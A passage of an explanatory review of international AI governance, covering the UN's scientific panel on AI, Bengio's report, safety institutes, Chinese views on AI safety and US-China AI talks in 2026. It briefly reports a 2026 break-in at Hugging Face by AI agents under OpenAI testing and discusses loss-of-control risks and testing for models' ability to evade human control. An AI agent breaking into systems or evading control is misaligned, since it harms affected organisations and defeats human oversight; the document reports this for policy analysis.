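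The authors called these ratings initial indications and did not choose a winner. They advised against the UN as host because a second, political report there could compromise the independence of the first, and because the UN lacked staff as knowledgeable as those at Britain's institute. But they thought that if the world could manage only one process, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

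### What the UN built

In September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel and a forum for governments. The UN General Assembly set out the details on August 26, 2025, in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* of the two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. They can also write shorter briefs when they see a need. Their mandate excludes military AI.

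More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 people the secretary-general had recommended. At their first meeting, on March 3, they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The United States and China each have two members on the panel. Neither the institutes' network nor the OECD could easily have included China this way.

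Governments have much less control over the panel's text than Pouget and colleagues recommended. According to the panel's FAQ, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The paper had considered a similar model, the UN committee on atomic radiation, but even there governments review drafts, though they do not approve them. The authors thought that this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is stable and less tied to economic and military rivalry.

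This was a deliberate choice. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a milder option, an advisory council that could review the annual report, but the resolution does not include one.

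Governments do have indirect influence over the panel. They appoint its members and question its co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year; a United Nations transcript records one such session in 2026. They can also reconsider the panel's mandate in 2027. They can apply pressure through funding too, because the General Assembly gave the panel no new budget and told the UN to support it from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

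The panel is also not fully independent of companies. Oweke notes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. Oweke also criticizes the resolution for leaving the panel's working rules vague, because governments could not agree on them.

### Faster than expected

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on July 1, 2026, four months after its first meeting. It prepared the report in more than 60 online meetings and one three-day session in person. The report covers health, jobs, the environment, human rights and child safety as well as advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues wanted this breadth from the UN, but they had expected this speed only from the other report. Because it was written so quickly, the report is preliminary, and the panel's members endorse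 it as a "broad consensus" rather than point by point.

They had also feared that scientists working under the UN would dilute the discussion of advanced AI, but so far that has not happened. The July report warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It listed the environment, child safety and governance tools as possible subjects for briefs, but the first brief dealt with that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in a September 21 press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control such agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control. If governments had needed to approve every line, the panel could hardly have responded within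 the same season, though Oweke's article points out that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

The UN has not produced the slow report that governments write together with scientists. It created a separate forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year and first met in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026. The scientists present their report there and the governments discuss it. The Dialogue cannot regulate anyone, and its co-chairs write the summary. Before the General Assembly reviews its digital agreements in 2027, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to seek "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for governing AI.

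This arrangement protects the science but loses the main benefit that Pouget and colleagues saw in the IPCC, which is that governments cannot easily dismiss findings they have approved. No government has approved any of the panel's findings. The 2027 consultations will be the first real sign of whether governments accept its conclusions anyway.

### Bengio's report and the institutes

Bengio's annual report on advanced AI still exists, so there are two reports. Its second edition appeared in 2026, and the UN panel cites it. The report did not move to any of the three proposed hosts. The UK government, which had commissioned it, again published the procedures for the second edition and kept an advisory panel of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Pouget and colleagues had suggested extending the British process until a permanent successor was ready. The process was extended, but the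 successor they had in mind was not created.

The link between the two reports is more personal than the authors proposed. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, which makes it easy to share knowledge. The two-track plan was meant to provide two different kinds of authority, but at present the reports have much the same kind. Both come from independent scientists, appear about once a year and cover the dangers of advanced AI. If a government distrusts Bengio's judgment, the second report will do little to reassure it.

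The safety institutes have grown in number but have not become a central international institution. Ten countries besides Britain now have similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Some of their cooperation is bilateral. In October 2026, for example, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and explore joint testing (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The UN panel counts the institutes' network among several venues that are "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggests a permanent platform at the UN.

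The institutes could still supply information that companies do not publish, which both reports lack. Pouget and colleagues thought the institutes were well placed to collect such data, remove commercial secrets and pass on the rest. But Britain's institute, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider highly effective, has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

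## Did China come to share concerns about AI safety?

International efforts to limit the risks of advanced AI will achieve little if China's leaders think those risks are imaginary. For years, outsiders could not tell what those leaders believed. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (August 2024), Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow in Carnegie's Asia program, argued that concern about catastrophic risks had spread among China's elite scientists and was starting to reach its top policymakers. He assessed only whether influential people in China believed in the risks, not whether the risks are real.

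### One word, two meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who promises *anquan* in AI may mean that people will keep control of powerful models, that hackers will not break into them, or that chatbots will not embarrass the Communist Party. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not show which meaning is intended.

A careless translation could have made China look far ahead of the West on AI safety. Its first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", but mainly to stop politically sensitive content from spreading. Senior leaders had also promised for years that AI would be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and the context suggested they meant national control over the technology. Evidence of shared concern about AI safety therefore has to fit only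 the narrower meaning of "safety/security".

### From the scientists to the Party

Sheehan's first example is a 2021 paper by Wen Gao, who directs a major research lab, and several coauthors. They wrote that if a system could improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, then without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had made this argument many times, but Gao's version mattered because he advised the government and was then the only scientist who had led the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, in a study session on AI.

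Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, spoke out more often after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 he worked with Bengio and others on the paper that later gave if-then commitments their name. The paper also asked large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes Yao comparing advanced AI to a new species at a Shanghai conference in July 2024. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. At the same conference, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility.

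In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and recommended red lines that AI developers should not cross. Yao and the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu both signed. Two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul pledges. Its pledge looked like stronger evidence of shared concern in 2024 than it does now, because by mid-2026 Zhipu had still not published the framework it promised.

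As a reason to think that the scientists' views would reach the leadership, Sheehan pointed out that academics fill China's advisory bodies and help to develop policy, whereas company executives have less influence on public debate than they do in the United States. One phrase seems to have reached the leadership this way. In 2021 an expert committee at the science ministry wrote that AI should stay "always under human control", and in October 2023 Xi Jinping, China's president, included nearly the same words in a statement of principles on governing AI. But the shared phrase is weak evidence of what Xi believes. When Colville (2024) asked in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* how well the leaders understood AI, Sheehan replied that "we don't really know" and that it had to be inferred from the people they listened to.

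### A clause in the Third Plenum decision

Sheehan's most important evidence came from the Third Plenum of July 2024, where the Party leadership set out its economic and social plans for the next five years. One brief clause of the meeting's decision reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the official translation. Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

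Because the clause was so short, Sheehan looked at its context. It appears in a section on national security, under public security governance, alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats. The decision covers content produced by generative AI elsewhere. Sheehan concluded that *anquan* here meant protection from large-scale dangers to the public and did not mean censorship.

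This reasoning works better for ruling out meanings than for choosing among the rest, because an AI system that crashed a power grid through an ordinary fault would fit beside industrial disasters as naturally as one that escaped human control.

The official commentaries were also inconclusive. The Party's explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations". A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, came much closer to Western concerns by calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable, but Singer and colleagues identify its writer as a provincial official from Jiangsu. In an August interview summarized by the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the head of China's internet regulator talked about safety testing and emergency response, but his examples of misuse were leaked personal data,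 fake information and violations of intellectual property.

Two weeks after Sheehan's article, a national standards committee published a framework that named biological weapons, cyberattacks and a future loss of control among the risks of AI. That supported his view that official concern was growing. But the newsletter noted that few of the framework's technical measures addressed those risks.

### Reasons for doubt

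Sheehan did not treat this evidence as conclusive. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but the declaration required nothing of it, and Chinese officials may have signed simply to avoid being shut out of international rule-making, which had often worried them. China's leaders also feared falling further behind the United States at least as much as they feared AI itself. Policy advisers liked to repeat a Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Sheehan therefore considered binding international agreements on advanced AI "a long shot". He had more hope for narrow technical cooperation, such as when the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

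*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), which appeared four days before his article, suggests that most people around the worried scientists did not share their concern. Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, where Yao and Gao are or have been deans, in April 2024. Eighty percent expected AI to do more good than harm. Seventeen percent worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 percent did not. Thirty-five percent would have supported a six-month worldwide pause in developing large AI systems, compared with about 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 poll.

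Eighty-five percent of the same students wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61 percent doubted that it would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li warn that these two answers match the government's positions, and that students who gave their WeChat IDs to be paid may have answered cautiously. The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, but American adults had done the same in an earlier poll.

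### The institute Sheehan was waiting for

Sheehan said that if China created a body like the British and American AI safety institutes, it would be a strong signal of official concern. The body's mission, leaders and powers would then show what the government wanted from it.

In February 2025, alongside the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing universities, state-backed laboratories and government research centers. Its main function is to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although some of its members do. When Singer and colleagues wrote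 in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

By Sheehan's criteria, the result is mixed. The group's leading figures include Yao and Xue Lan, a government adviser who has also signed warnings about catastrophic risks. A launch document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks". But the group's powers fit the less flattering explanation, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly because it wanted a part in international discussions.

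They found better signs of domestic action elsewhere. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. But the leadership's immediate priority was still economic growth, especially after DeepSeek's success that January. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes a longer cycle in which policy swings between control and growth, depending on how strong China's leaders think their technology and economy are. If this is right, the attention to safety in 2024 could fade or return even if no one's view of the risks changes.

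### Safety in parallel

In May 2026 President Trump visited Xi in Beijing, after which the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposed a modest purpose for it, which he called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other did. The dialogue would help both do this better and let each see roughly what the other was doing, and any binding agreements would be a bonus.

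He most wanted the two sides to share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Sharing these tests is risky because learning to test for an ability can help someone build it. As a rough guide, he suggested that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. He also thought Americans could learn from China's system for registering and testing models without copying its censorship.

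American officials cannot simply trust a Chinese claim to be testing for some risk, but the plan does not depend on trust, because after a long technical discussion they can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about the risk. Sheehan admits that serious thought does not guarantee action, and the gap between the two may be wide. CnAISDA's experts, for example, understand the risks very well but have no power to make companies address them.

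He also opposes loosening American export controls on chips in exchange for more safety work from China, because he doubts that a government can do such work well as a grudging concession. He accepts that the whole approach may not be enough if the technology moves quickly.

### Rejection or skepticism?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of advanced AI. He argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed, and asked for tighter chip controls to protect that lead. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Another *Global Times* article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

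In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) argue that Chinese officials were angry because the proposal was combined with an attack on the Communist Party, not because they rejected slowing down as such. No Chinese official had responded when OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies made similar appeals in June and July. In China's wider technology and policy circles, Sheehan and Zhuang found skepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible. Some influential policy experts told them in conversation that they were increasingly worried and saw slowing down as one possible response.

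The comparison with the summer is persuasive, but outsiders cannot check private conversations, and some prominent people have been much blunter in public. Gao, whose 2021 paper was Sheehan's first piece of evidence, said at a Hong Kong forum on December 2 that "development is paramount," according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Scientists can fear a catastrophe and still oppose restrictions, so their warnings are a poor guide to the policies they will support.

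Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, is less hopeful than Sheehan. In SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Lee argues that China's main debate over AI is between speed and political control. When the minister of state security listed six kinds of AI risk in September 2026, he began with hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. Lee grants that some people in China worry about losing control of AI, but they have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Jobs are another competing concern. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a sharp rise in fears of unemployment, which seem to have reached senior officials.

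The strongest recent evidence for Sheehan's view is a mid-November article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, which warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

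### What the two governments wrote and what they said

The US and Chinese governments have put very little in writing. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, each published a short text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both texts provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main difference is that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", while China's State Council used "AI". Neither government promised to slow down or to restrict any model.

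The leaders' statements were less cooperative. Ten days before the meeting, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Just before the talks, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi said that AI must stay under human control, and Lee asks whose control Xi meant.

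On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue much as Sheehan had. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but this was not a joint commitment. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Sheehan also wanted to keep safety separate from bargaining, which may be hard because the September discussions were part of consultations on trade and the economy, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

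Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November. Trump said afterward they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these were. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's written record of the meeting, which jacquesthibs calls short, adds little detail.
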